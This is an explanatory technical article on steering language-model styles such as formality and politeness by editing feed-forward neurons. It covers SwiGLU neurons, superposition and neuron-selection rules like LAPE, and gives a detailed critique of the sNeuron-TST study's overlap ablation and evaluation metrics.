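# Steering language-model attributes with neuron interventions: how overlapping attribute neurons limit targeted control

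## Neurons, attributes and what it means for two attributes to share neurons

Steering a language model means changing what it writes by altering its internal values while it runs, without retraining it. The target is usually one attribute of the text, which is a property that can vary while the content stays much the same, such as formality, politeness, a personality trait or the language of the reply. Some methods work on individual neurons. To steer formality, for example, researchers look for neurons that respond when the model reads or writes formal text, then switch those neurons off, turn them up or set them to new values.

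Many of these neurons also respond to informal text, polite text, or something unrelated to style. An edit meant only to make a reply less formal can therefore also make it ruder or less fluent. It is still unclear how much this limits control, and most of the evidence comes from open models with about 3 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). How to interpret that evidence also depends heavily on how the researchers define a neuron and the rule they use to assign neurons to attributes.

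### The gated feed-forward layer

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, typically a few thousand numbers long. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. A layer consists of attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The neurons discussed here are the units in the middle of the feed-forward network.

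In most recent open models these units are gated. The usual variant goes by the name SwiGLU, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe such a neuron by three weight vectors. A gate vector gᵢ and an input vector uᵢ read from the residual stream, and an output vector wᵢ writes to it. If x is the residual stream after normalisation, the activation of neuron i is

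aᵢ = Swish(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

and the neuron adds aᵢ × wᵢ to the residual stream. The dot products measure how strongly x points along each reading vector. Swish is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes negative ones to nearly zero, so when the gate term is clearly negative the neuron contributes next to nothing. The layer's whole output is just the sum of these contributions over all its neurons.

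The second factor, uᵢ · x, can have either sign. When the gate is open, the neuron adds its output vector if uᵢ · x is positive and subtracts it if uᵢ · x is negative. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a neuron with strong positive activations on the English pronoun "it" and negative ones on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Calling that neuron "active" on both is accurate but hides the fact that it pushes the output in opposite directions.

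### Four ways to change a neuron

Zeroing sets the neuron's activation aᵢ to 0, scaling multiplies it by a constant, adding shifts it by a fixed amount bᵢ, and replacing overwrites it with a fixed value, often the neuron's average on text that has the desired attribute. In each case, the direct change to the residual stream is (new activation − old activation) × wᵢ, where wᵢ is the neuron's output vector. Intervening on one neuron can therefore directly move the residual stream only along that vector, forwards or backwards.

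Zeroing and scaling have no effect on a neuron whose activation is already 0 at a given token, but adding and replacing can make it contribute to the layer's output. Replacing also removes the neuron's normal variation from token to token, which is why Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) prefer adding in *Language Arithmetics*. Adding also worked better than replacing when they forced Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. Adding a fixed bᵢ to the activation of each neuron in a set shifts the layer's output by the sum of all the bᵢ × wᵢ at every token. This is equivalent to adding a steering vector, a fixed direction that pushes a layer's activations toward an attribute, except that this vector must be a combination of the chosen neurons' output vectors.

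Where an edit is made in the formula matters when it adds a value, but not when it zeroes or multiplies one. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) zeroes the gate output, Swish(gᵢ · x), or multiplies it by 1 + α, which has the same effect as doing so to the whole activation. Adding b to the gate output changes the activation by b × (uᵢ · x), whose sign depends on the token, so the edit can add the neuron's output vector at one word and subtract it at the next. *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* (Deng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) defines its neurons at the gate. To strengthen a trait, it adds to the values of one set of neurons and caps those of the opposite set at zero.

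### Why attributes share neurons

A neuron that responds to several distinct concepts is polysemantic. One example is neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it, a small instruction-tuned model from Google. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) breaks this neuron's gate vector down into channels that respond to time markers, negation and words from graphical interface programming, which have no obvious connection to one another.

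The standard explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five artificial features with two numbers. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The five directions are not at right angles, so the features interfere, and one active feature looks a little like several others being slightly active. This seldom does harm when features are rare, because two of them seldom occur together.

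When features are arranged as a pentagon in a plane, each of the two axes carries part of several features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains polysemantic neurons this way. The architecture sets the axes and training sets the feature directions, so the two need not line up. In feed-forward layers, the activation function acts on each unit separately, which pulls features somewhat toward the axes. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for its coordinates. But alignment cannot be complete when there are more features than neurons, because the pigeonhole principle rules out a separate neuron for every feature, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes.

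It is less clear how well this account fits style. Elhage and colleagues were unsure what carries over from toy models to real networks, and their argument relies on features being rare. Formality is not rare in that sense, because a formal reply is formal throughout, and often polite throughout as well. Any interference between formality and politeness would then occur at every token of such a reply instead of occasionally.

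Two attributes can also share neurons because the same words express both. For example, a neuron that promotes the word "sir" raises both formality and politeness. This sharing does not involve superposition, so a better decomposition of the network would not remove the link between the attributes. An overlap figure alone is not enough to determine whether neurons are shared for this reason or because of superposition.

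### Predicting an attribute and causing it

Most selection rules choose neurons based on when they are active, but steering depends on how changing a neuron's value affects the text. A neuron's activity predicts this effect less reliably than one might hope.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021) gave the classic demonstration on single neurons in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. They worked mainly with multilingual BERT, an early model, and defined neurons as the 768 coordinates of a layer's word representation rather than as feed-forward units. They used three methods to rank these neurons by importance for grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender. Two used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict the attribute from the neurons' values. The third, called Probeless, ranked neurons by how much their average value differed between, say,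 masculine and feminine words.

Neuron rankings are usually tested by how well a classifier can predict the attribute from the top-ranked neurons. Probeless usually did worse than the other two rankings on this test, but the order changed when Antverg and Belinkov edited the neurons' values and looked at which words the model predicted. For English tense in layer 2, editing 30 neurons from the Probeless ranking changed the word's tense and nothing else in 38% of cases. With the Gaussian probe's ranking, which was often the best for prediction, it took 150 neurons to reach 26%.

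The kind of intervention mattered at least as much. For Spanish gender in layer 2, zeroing the top 50 neurons produced no targeted changes and an overall error rate of 1%. Shifting the same 50 neurons toward the average of the other gender produced 37% targeted changes. In most of the settings tested, zeroing about 400 of the 768 neurons in that layer had no visible effect. A null result from zeroing is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has no influence on an attribute, because other neurons may carry the same information and zero is not the value that represents "feminine".

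The successful edit also made 12% of the predictions wrong in some way other than gender, which brought its overall error rate to 49%. Antverg and Belinkov concluded that Probeless tends to pick neurons that the model uses, including some that the model uses for other attributes.

More recent work finds the same gap in sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, in the hope that each will stand for one concept. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gave features in Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) two scores. The input score measures how well a feature's associated words match the words that activate it. The output score measures how much turning the feature up raises the probability of its associated words. Features rarely scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 responded reliably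 to the word "primary", but turning it up had no effect at low strength and made the model repeat "school" at high strength, as though the previous word had been "primary".

After discarding features with low output scores, Arad and colleagues report steering two to three times better than earlier results with sparse autoencoders. The filter explains only part of that gain, because their unfiltered runs on the 9B model already beat the earlier results. On that model, filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, while plain prompting scored about 1.07 at both. Choosing features by their effect therefore helps, but how much varies a lot between layers. Consistent with this, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, choosing the features with the strongest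 statistical association to a behaviour is not the best way to steer it. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between association and control for language neurons in Llama and Gemma models, where they could read grammatical properties out of the deeper layers but found no small set of neurons that selectively controlled them.

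Saying that two attributes share neurons can mean that the same neurons respond to both attributes or that the same neurons produce both. These are separate claims, and nearly all published overlap figures are about the first.

### Activation probability entropy

The most common rule for selecting neurons in this literature is language activation probability entropy (LAPE). Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) devised it in *Language-Specific Neurons* to find neurons for particular languages, and others have since applied it to styles.

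1. Run the model on a large sample of text for each attribute. For each neuron and each attribute, record the share of tokens on which the gate output is above zero. This is the activation probability p.
2. Divide the neuron's probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1. Call the results q.
3. Compute the entropy H = −Σ q ln q. It is low when the neuron is active mostly for one attribute and high when it is active about equally for all.
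4. Drop every neuron whose activation probability never exceeds a threshold, set at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities in the model. From the rest, keep those with the lowest entropy, up to 1% of all neurons.
5. Assign each remaining neuron to every attribute for which its probability exceeds that same threshold.

For the attributes formal and informal, a neuron with activation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33 and is selective. A neuron with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 is hardly selective, because its entropy of 0.69 is very close to the maximum for two attributes, ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

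A low-entropy neuron can still be assigned to more than one attribute, because step 5 doesn't use entropy and compares each probability with the threshold separately. If the neuron with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5 passes step 4 and the threshold is 0.45, step 5 assigns it to both attributes. With a threshold of 0.515, the value Tang and colleagues report for LLaMA-2 70B, step 5 assigns it only to the first.

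Attributes can easily share neurons when there are many of them. A neuron that is always active for two of seven languages and never for the other five has an entropy of 0.69, well below the maximum of 1.95, so it looks selective and belongs to both languages. LAPE selected roughly 23,000 neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, and the counts for the seven languages add up to about 34,500, an average of one and a half languages per neuron.

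With only two attributes, the rule assigns a neuron to both only if both of its probabilities reach 0.515. These probabilities are most unequal when one is 1 and the other is 0.515, which gives an entropy of 0.64. Every shared neuron therefore has an entropy between 0.64 and the maximum of 0.693. Such a neuron can be among the 1% most selective only if nearly all the candidates are unselective. This can happen because step 4 fills its 1% quota whether or not the model contains any selective neurons.

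*Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer* (Lai, Hangya and Fraser, 2024) applied the method to text by Democratic and Republican politicians and found that nearly 95% of the selected neurons in Llama 3 8B overlapped. This is probably because most neurons are active about equally often on both kinds of text. In that case, about 5% of all neurons would clear the threshold, nearly all of them for both parties, and the rule would keep the most selective fifth of those, even if they were barely selective. The overlap would then show that counting how often gates open barely distinguishes the two kinds of text, and would be little evidence about partisan neurons.

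The rule also ignores how far a gate opens and counts only how often, so a neuron that is always weakly on for informal text and always strongly on for formal text appears completely unselective. It ignores the sign of uᵢ · x too. Suppose a neuron's gate is always open, and the neuron adds its output vector in formal text and subtracts it in informal text. This neuron would be very useful for controlling formality, but its LAPE entropy is 0.69 and, if it passes the selection rule at all, it is classified as shared.

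### Judging an overlap figure

The percentage overlap between two sets of neurons depends on which total is used. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gurgurov and colleagues found 250 neurons that LAPE assigned to both Dutch and Afrikaans. These make up 76.5% of the Dutch neurons, 59.0% of the Afrikaans neurons, and about 50% of the two sets combined (the Jaccard similarity).

Measured overlap also needs to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two sets of sizes A and B drawn at random from N neurons share A × B / N neurons on average. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 feed-forward neurons each, 458,752 in all, so two random sets of 10,000 share about 218 neurons, or 2.2% of each set. Larger lists overlap more by chance alone. Two random lists that each contain 30% of the neurons share, on average, 30% of their entries. Antverg and Belinkov calculated this baseline for their own lists. Spanish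 number and French number shared 70 of their top 100 neurons, compared with the 13 expected by chance among 768 neurons.

The right pool size N is not always obvious. Tang and colleagues assigned 5,153 neurons of LLaMA-2 70B to Chinese and 5,216 to Japanese. Random sets of those sizes would share about 12 neurons (0.2%) if drawn from all 2.29 million in the model, but about 1,170 (roughly 23%) if drawn from the 23,000 that LAPE had already selected. Tang and colleagues mention an overlap of about 25% between the two languages, which Lai and colleagues mistakenly cite as the overlap between Chinese and English. If the 25% figure applies to this model, it is far above the first baseline but close to the second.

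Even the correct random baseline can be too low, because some neurons are active on almost any English text. The method that Lai and colleagues went on to propose begins by listing up to 10,000 neurons with the highest activation values for each style. Two such lists would overlap far more than 2.2% even if the texts differed only in topic. A better check is to split one formal corpus into random halves and compare the lists the rule produces for each half. If the halves share 96% of their neurons, a 95% overlap between formal and informal text means almost no difference in style, while a 60% overlap means a large one.

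At the other end, an overlap of zero may simply result from the rule used to select neurons. Lai and colleagues remove from each of their two lists any neuron that also appears on the other. Deng and colleagues assign a neuron to the positive side of a personality trait if its activation probability is more than 10 percentage points higher there than on the negative side, and to the negative side if it is more than 10 points lower, so no neuron can be assigned to both. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) adapts LAPE to autoencoder features. It assigns a feature to every language in which its activation probability is at least half its maximum, then keeps only the features assigned to a single language.

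The example below applies these rules to three imaginary neurons, assuming each passes the other filters and the LAPE threshold is 0.515.

| Activation probability, formal / informal | Entropy | Tang and colleagues | Andrylie and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.33 | formal | formal | formal |
| 0.90 / 0.55 | 0.66 | both | dropped | formal |
| 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.69 | both | dropped | neither |

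The neurons are the same in every column. The neuron in the middle row is active on more than half of all informal tokens, yet under the rule of Deng and colleagues it counts only as a formal neuron. Such rules may well produce better edits, though experiments would have to test that. But the empty intersection is not evidence that the model uses separate neurons for the two attributes. The rule of Deng and colleagues also separates only the two ends of one trait, so a neuron can still belong to both extroversion and agreeableness.

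### What sharing rules out, and what it does not

Suppose we know the causal effects of two neurons. Raising neuron 1 by one unit of activation raises a formality score by 0.5 and a politeness score by 0.4. Raising neuron 2 by one unit raises formality by 0.3 and lowers politeness by 0.4. Both neurons affect both attributes, so both are shared in the strictest sense. We want to lower the formality score by 1 without changing the politeness score.

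Lowering neuron 1 by 2 units changes formality by −1.0, as intended, but also changes politeness by −0.8. Using a different strength doesn't help, because changing this neuron alone always moves the two scores in the ratio 5 to 4. Lowering each neuron by 1.25 units changes formality by −1.25 × (0.5 + 0.3) = −1.0. The two neurons' effects on politeness cancel, so it changes by −1.25 × (0.4 − 0.4) = 0.

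Switching a single shared neuron on or off therefore can't change one attribute alone, but editing shared neurons jointly may. Zeroing is poorly suited to joint edits because each neuron's current activation determines how much the edit changes it. If neuron 1 has an activation of 2 and neuron 2 has an activation of 0.5, zeroing both changes politeness by −0.6. Some methods exclude every shared neuron from the edit, which would leave no neurons to edit in this example.

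Joint edits fail when neurons' effects on the attributes are too similar in proportion. If neuron 2 had effects of 0.25 and 0.2, exactly half those of neuron 1, no combination of the two could change formality without changing politeness. Nearly proportional effects are almost as bad. If neuron 2's effects were 0.5 and 0.35, raising neuron 1 by 14 units and lowering neuron 2 by 16 would work in theory. But these are huge changes for a net effect of 1, and a small error in any of the four estimated effects would outweigh it. Holding more attributes fixed requires at least as many neurons as attributes, and the neurons' effects must differ enough from one another. Overlap counts don't measure this difference. Two attributes could share every neuron and be easy to separate, or share only a few and be hard to separate because those few produce most of the effect on both.

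The linear calculation treats effects as constant and additive, which they are not. A neuron's contribution to the residual stream passes through the normalisation, attention and gates of later layers, so an effect of 0.5 per unit on one prompt may be 0.1 on another or change sign. Measurements of small neuron sets confirm that one neuron's effect can also depend on another's value. Effects also change with the strength of the intervention. When Arad and colleagues moderately amplified a Gemma 2 feature for "hair", the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. When they amplified it further, the model wrote "hair" over and over. The linear calculation is a fair guide to small edits, but a solution that requires changes of +14 and −16 units is well outside the range where it can be trusted.

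## Formality and politeness: removing the neurons that two styles share

If a neuron responds to both formal and informal text, the simplest precaution is to leave it out of the edit. In 2024, Lai and colleagues built a method called sNeuron-TST around this idea. TST stands for text style transfer, which means rewriting a sentence in another style while keeping its meaning. They tested the method on Llama 3, mostly the 8B version, and concluded that excluding shared neurons from the edit is critical. Their experiments give fairly good evidence that the remaining neurons influence style, but much weaker evidence that editing the shared neurons was the problem.

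### Selecting neurons for one style only

The experiments cover six pairs of styles: formal and informal, polite and impolite, toxic and neutral, Democratic and Republican, Shakespearean and modern English, and positive and negative reviews. Each pair gives two directions, so there are 12 tasks. In each task, the model receives a fixed instruction, without worked examples, to rewrite a sentence from the source style into the target style and keep its meaning.

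The entropy rule, LAPE, selected neurons for the two parties that overlapped by nearly 95%. This is a problem for edits that switch neurons off. Zeroing the Democratic neurons is meant to make Democratic text sound Republican, and zeroing the Republican neurons is meant to do the reverse. With so much overlap, the two edits are nearly the same despite their opposite goals.

sNeuron-TST replaces LAPE with a simpler rule:

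1. Run the model on text in each style, using between 18,000 and 100,000 training sentences depending on the pair, and record the activation values of the feed-forward neurons.
2. For each style, keep the neurons with positive values, sort them from highest to lowest and take the top k. Lai and colleagues tried 20 values of k, from 500 to 10,000, and chose among them on validation data.
3. Delete from each list every neuron that also appears on the other.
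4. While the model rewrites a sentence, set the neurons that remain on the source style's list to zero.

Step 3 depends on which side of a cutoff a neuron falls, not on how much its two values differ. Suppose a neuron needs an activation value of 2.5 to make either list. A neuron with values of 2.6 on formal text and 2.4 on informal text counts as formal only, although it hardly distinguishes between them. One with values of 6.0 and 3.0 makes both lists, so the method leaves it alone, although it is twice as active on formal text. One with values of 2.0 and 0.1 is the most selective of the three but makes neither list. Some "source-only" neurons may therefore have little to do with the source style.

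### Switching off the source, the target or both

For formality and politeness, Lai and colleagues zeroed the source-only neurons, the target-only neurons, or both sets. They measured style accuracy, the percentage of outputs that a classifier assigns to the target style, and perplexity under GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Perplexity measures how poorly GPT-2 predicts the text, and they treat lower perplexity as a sign of more fluent text. Each cell below gives accuracy, then perplexity.

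| Neurons zeroed | Informal → formal | Formal → informal | Impolite → polite | Polite → impolite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.00 / 92.5 | 11.20 / 87.7 | 79.50 / 105.4 | 14.80 / 92.3 |
| Source-only | 80.53 / 104.2 | 13.63 / 96.8 | 80.06 / 127.3 | 19.37 / 105.1 |
| Target-only | 76.25 / 113.1 | 8.51 / 106.2 | 65.50 / 136.1 | 9.27 / 112.5 |
| Both | 78.42 / 108.2 | 9.27 / 100.8 | 73.48 / 131.2 | 10.36 / 108.6 |

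The polite-only neurons are the target set when the model makes text polite and the source set when it makes text impolite. Zeroing them lowered accuracy by 14.0 points in the first task and raised it by 4.6 in the second, whereas general damage to the model would have lowered both. Zeroing the impolite-only neurons raised accuracy by 0.6 points in the first task and lowered it by 5.5 in the second. The two formality sets behave the same way, so in all eight cases zeroing target neurons lowered accuracy and zeroing source neurons raised it, as expected.

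Both lists start with k neurons and lose the same shared ones, so the source-only and target-only sets are equal in size. The opposite effects therefore can't come from zeroing more neurons on one side.

The effects on formality are small, though. If the stated test sets of 500 sentences for formality and 2,000 for politeness apply to each direction, an accuracy of 80% on formality has a standard error of about 1.8 points. No single formality change clearly exceeds sampling noise, although the larger politeness changes do.

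Zeroing was also much better at suppressing a style than at producing one. Across the four directions, removing target neurons lowered the score by 6.5 points on average, while removing source neurons raised it by 2.0. This makes sense, because switching off neurons that promote blunt wording still leaves the rest of the model to produce polite wording.

The effects of the two edits are not additive. In the impolite-to-polite task, the changes from each edit alone sum to a loss of 13.4 points, but zeroing both sets of neurons together lost 6.0. In the polite-to-impolite task, the separate changes sum to a loss of 1.0 point, but zeroing both sets lost 4.4.

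All of these edits raised perplexity. Source-only zeroing raised it by 10 to 21%, and target-only zeroing by 21 to 29%. Zeroing both sets affects twice as many neurons as zeroing the target set, yet it raised perplexity less in all four directions, so the number of neurons switched off doesn't explain the increase. Lai and colleagues suggest that one-sided zeroing biases word choice, so that the model outputs words of the remaining style without forming a good sentence.

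### Contrastive decoding as a repair

To restore fluency, Lai and colleagues changed how the model chooses each next token. They adapted DoLa, an existing decoding method that compares predictions from different layers. Although a transformer normally predicts the next token from its last layer, one can apply the same output step to the residual stream at any earlier layer and get a provisional prediction. If p_N(x) is the final probability of token x and p_M(x) is its probability at an earlier layer M, DoLa scores the token by

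log [p_N(x) / p_M(x)]

and turns the scores back into probabilities. Tokens that are too improbable at the final layer are not eligible. A token with a probability of 0.3 at both layers scores 0. A token that rises from 0.02 to 0.2 scores ln 10, about 2.3, and becomes the favourite even though its final probability is lower.

At each step, the method picks as layer M the candidate layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's. DoLa draws its candidates from the early layers, while sNeuron-TST uses the last four because Lai and colleagues found most of their style-only neurons there. This concentration might have little to do with style. If activation values are generally larger in late layers, ranking neurons from all layers together will select late ones for almost any text.

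Adding contrastive decoding to source-only zeroing lowered perplexity from 104.2 to 90.8 for informal to formal and from 127.3 to 104.9 for impolite to polite. In all 12 directions, the full method had lower perplexity than the unedited model. It is hard to see why from the decoding formula, which favours tokens whose probability jumps late. On Lai and colleagues' account, those are the words that zeroing has promoted. Lai and colleagues report only accuracy for contrastive decoding on an unedited model, so one can't tell how much of the drop in perplexity comes from repairing the damage done by zeroing and how much the decoding would have produced anyway.

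Contrastive decoding also accounts for a good part of the method's accuracy gain, but only when combined with zeroing neurons. In separate tests of the two steps on toxicity and authorship, decoding alone lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 points across the four transfer directions, but added 0.4 to 5.0 points on top of zeroing. For Shakespeare to modern English, accuracy rose from 63.80 unedited to 68.39 with zeroing and 73.40 with both.

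The full method outperformed the unedited model in every direction, by 3.6 points on average. It also outperformed three neuron-selection methods from multilingual research in most directions, but those ran without contrastive decoding, so these results can't isolate the effect of removing shared neurons. Lai and colleagues measure that effect with a separate ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed.

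### Does the overlap cause the loss?

The ablation compares accuracy with the shared neurons included and with them removed. The unedited model's accuracy, from the main results, is added here.

| Direction | Unedited | Shared neurons included | Shared neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal → formal | 80.00 | 74.00 | 79.40 |
| Formal → informal | 11.20 | 12.20 | 13.63 |
| Toxic → neutral | 47.67 | 47.57 | 49.78 |
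| Neutral → toxic | 29.04 | 28.44 | 29.82 |
| Democratic → Republican | 35.50 | 40.90 | 37.51 |
| Republican → Democratic | 48.20 | 44.80 | 49.70 |
| Impolite → polite | 79.50 | 77.10 | 80.10 |
| Polite → impolite | 14.80 | 18.20 | 21.73 |
| Shakespeare → modern | 63.80 | 55.80 | 63.00 |
| Modern → Shakespeare | 43.80 | 44.60 | 45.42 |
| Positive → negative | 76.40 | 78.90 | 79.75 |
| Negative → positive | 52.80 | 48.00 | 51.70 |
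| Average | 48.56 | 47.54 | 50.13 |

Removing the shared neurons from the edit raised accuracy in 11 of the 12 directions, by an average of 2.6 points across all 12. The exception was Democratic to Republican, where accuracy fell by 3.4 points. Compared with the unedited model, the average gain is only 1.6 points, and more than a third of the total gain comes from polite to impolite. In three directions, the edited model did worse than the unedited one. In informal to formal, which is typical of these, accuracy was 80.0 before any edit, fell to 74.0 with the shared neurons included, and recovered to 79.4 without them.

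The bigger problem is that the ablation probably changed more than the overlap. The figures with shared neurons included are identical to those of the LAPE baseline in the main results in all 12 directions. If the other column comes from sNeuron-TST's own selection rule, as seems most likely, the comparison switches from an entropy rule to a top-k rule as well as removing the overlap. The two rules select different neurons, and almost certainly a different number of them. Any of these changes could explain the 2.6-point difference.

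The second column might instead come from LAPE lists with the common neurons deleted, which would keep the selection rule fixed but drastically change the number of neurons. LAPE's 1% quota comes to about 4,600 neurons in Llama 3 8B, and at 95% overlap only a few hundred would remain for the two parties together. Zeroing a few hundred neurons may do less harm than zeroing thousands, whether or not the neurons are shared.

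The second reading would at least explain why the paper's figures disagree. For eight directions, the paper reports results for source-only zeroing without contrastive decoding in two places, and the figures match for only one direction. For toxic to neutral, the result is 49.78 in the overlap ablation and 52.63 in the ablation of the decoding step. For Shakespeare to modern English, the results are 63.00 and 68.39. The average discrepancy is 1.7 points, about as large as the gain over the unedited model. Using the alternative figures wherever they exist raises that gain from 1.6 to 2.2 points.

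Two other patterns in the results are relevant to the claim. The first supports it, and the second counts against it. In five of the six pairs, and in all six on the 70B model, the LAPE edit improved steering in one direction and worsened it in the other. For example, it made outputs more Republican whichever party was the target. This would be expected if both directions received nearly the same edit. It may also explain the exception in the ablation, since LAPE's edit happened to push toward the Republican side and removing the shared neurons took away that push. So heavy overlap probably did stop LAPE from steering in opposite directions.

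The second pattern counts against overlap as the main explanation. One of the three borrowed methods, which Lai and colleagues label PNMA, picks neurons that are active on a source sentence and inactive on the matching target sentence. This should exclude most shared neurons, although a neuron could still enter both lists through different sentence pairs. Yet PNMA did worst of all, so excluding shared neurons is not enough to make zeroing work. On the 70B model, it lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 directions, by an average of 5.4 points, compared with 0.9 for the LAPE edit.

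The appendices contain no run that zeroes an equal number of random neurons, which would test whether any edit of that size has a similar effect. They also don't report repeated runs or the spread of results. A single pass over 500 test sentences can only produce multiples of 0.2%, so the 13.63% accuracy for formal to informal must reflect something else, such as averaging or discarded outputs, but the paper doesn't explain it. Sampling noise alone probably can't explain the average gains, since each average over 12 directions has a standard error of only about 0.6 points. That estimate leaves out variation from the choice of k and from whatever made the two sets of figures differ.

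The appendices repeat the main comparison on Llama 3 70B. The full method again improved every direction, with an average gain of 4.9 points, compared with 3.6 on the 8B model. This is evidence that the method as a whole works on more than one model. But the 70B runs don't include the overlap ablation or the separate tests of source and target neurons. In their follow-up, *Neuron Activation Modulation for Text Style Transfer*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2025) copied the sNeuron-TST figures instead of rerunning the method, so it doesn't provide an independent check.

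A fair test would use one selection rule and change only whether the zeroed neurons are shared. If the subtraction leaves 1,000 source-only neurons, for example, the comparison edits would zero 1,000 shared neurons, 1,000 random neurons from the full source list, and 1,000 random neurons from the same layers. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) includes the last kind of control, zeroing a random set of the same size as each group of neurons it studies.

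Zeroing the same number of neurons in each edit is not quite enough for a fair comparison, because zeroing changes some neurons far more than others. Neurons near the top of both lists are likely to be especially active, so zeroing 1,000 of them would be a stronger intervention than zeroing 1,000 source-only ones. The edits should therefore also make equally large total changes to the residual stream and use the same decoding method. If source-only neurons still gave the best results, the likely reason would be that they exclude the neurons the two styles share. If the random draw from the full source list did just as well, the problem with LAPE would have another cause.

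### Copying and the difference between directions

The choice of neurons affects success much less than the direction of the rewrite. The unedited 8B model succeeded 80% of the time at making informal text formal and 11% of the time at the reverse. It succeeded 80% of the time at making impolite text polite and 15% of the time at the reverse. The full method raised the success rates in the two weak directions only to 14% and 23%, and with the 70B model those rates reached 16% and 25%.

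Lai and colleagues blame language models' tendency to give safe responses and the training data, which they say contains more polite, neutral and formal text than the opposite. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't test either.

Copying is a more direct cause. When asked to make polite sentences impolite, the unedited 8B model returned 34% of them unchanged. A copy keeps the original's meaning and fluency but doesn't change its style. The problem is older than large language models. *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022) found that all the systems it tested shared more word sequences with the source sentence than human rewrites did.

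But exact copying can explain only part of the failure. If every copy counts as a failure, copies make up about 40% of the failures in the polite-to-impolite task, and the success rate among the remaining outputs is only about 22%. Many of the other failed outputs probably differ from the input by a few words but are still polite.

The neuron-editing methods all reduced copying to some degree, and sNeuron-TST reduced it the most. This could explain its gains, because an edit that merely disrupts copying could raise accuracy in both directions without carrying any information about style. It can't be the full explanation, because zeroing target-only neurons lowered accuracy while zeroing equally many source-only neurons raised it. But it could account for much of the small gain from source-only zeroing. A random-neuron control would have tested that too, as would a prompt that forbids returning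 the sentence unchanged.

*Politeness Transfer* (2020), which introduced the politeness dataset, took its sentences from the emails of the energy company Enron and set the task of turning instructions into polite requests. It treats a sentence as polite if a classifier scores it above 90%, and notes that politeness, unlike sentiment, does not have two clearly defined poles. The "impolite" sentences are probably mostly plain instructions, not rude ones. A neuron that responds to them might therefore be responding to instructions as much as to impoliteness, and it is unclear what a model should write when asked for the impolite version.

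### What the scores measure

The formality classifier makes the difference between the two directions look slightly larger than it is. According to its Hugging Face model card, it recognises 96.3% of formal English sentences but only 72.6% of informal ones. It gives "Hey, what's up?" an 88% probability of being formal. A model that copied every sentence unchanged would therefore score about 27% at making informal text formal and about 4% at making formal text informal.

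To correct for these errors, let t be the share of outputs that are truly informal. The classifier will then label 0.726t + 0.037(1 − t) of the outputs informal. Setting this equal to the observed 0.112 gives t ≈ 0.11. The same correction lowers the informal-to-formal success rate from 80% to about 76%. The classifier's average error rates therefore don't explain the asymmetry, although it may well do worse on half-changed sentences than on those in its test set.

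The other classifiers are accurate on their own test data, but that data may not resemble the rewrites. Hugging Face's *Multilingual Politeness Classification Model* reaches 89.2% on English. Hugging Face's *distilbert-political-tweets* reaches 90.8% on tweets that US senators wrote in the first year of the Biden administration. The political sentences in the rewriting task come from a dataset published in 2018, and political topics had changed between then and the tweets. Its scores may partly reflect those topics.

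*Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared such automatic scores with human ratings, though for sentiment and toxicity, not formality or politeness. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no linear relation. In English, classifier accuracy correlated with human ratings of style at 0.51 for sentiment and 0.36 for toxicity. GPT-2 perplexity correlated with human ratings of fluency at only 0.13 for sentiment and 0.06 for toxicity.

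The reliance on GPT-2 perplexity is a serious problem for the claim that contrastive decoding repairs fluency, because the measure may penalise successful changes to an informal style. Language models assign low probability to slang, missing punctuation and unusual spelling, so good informal text can score worse than a formal sentence the steered model failed to change.

The scores for preserving content have a similar weakness. Lai and colleagues compute them as the cosine similarity between embeddings of the source sentence and the rewrite, so an exact copy gets the highest possible score, while a good rewrite can get a low one. In their example, "Sorry about that." and "I apologize for the inconvenience caused." have a similarity of only 0.447.

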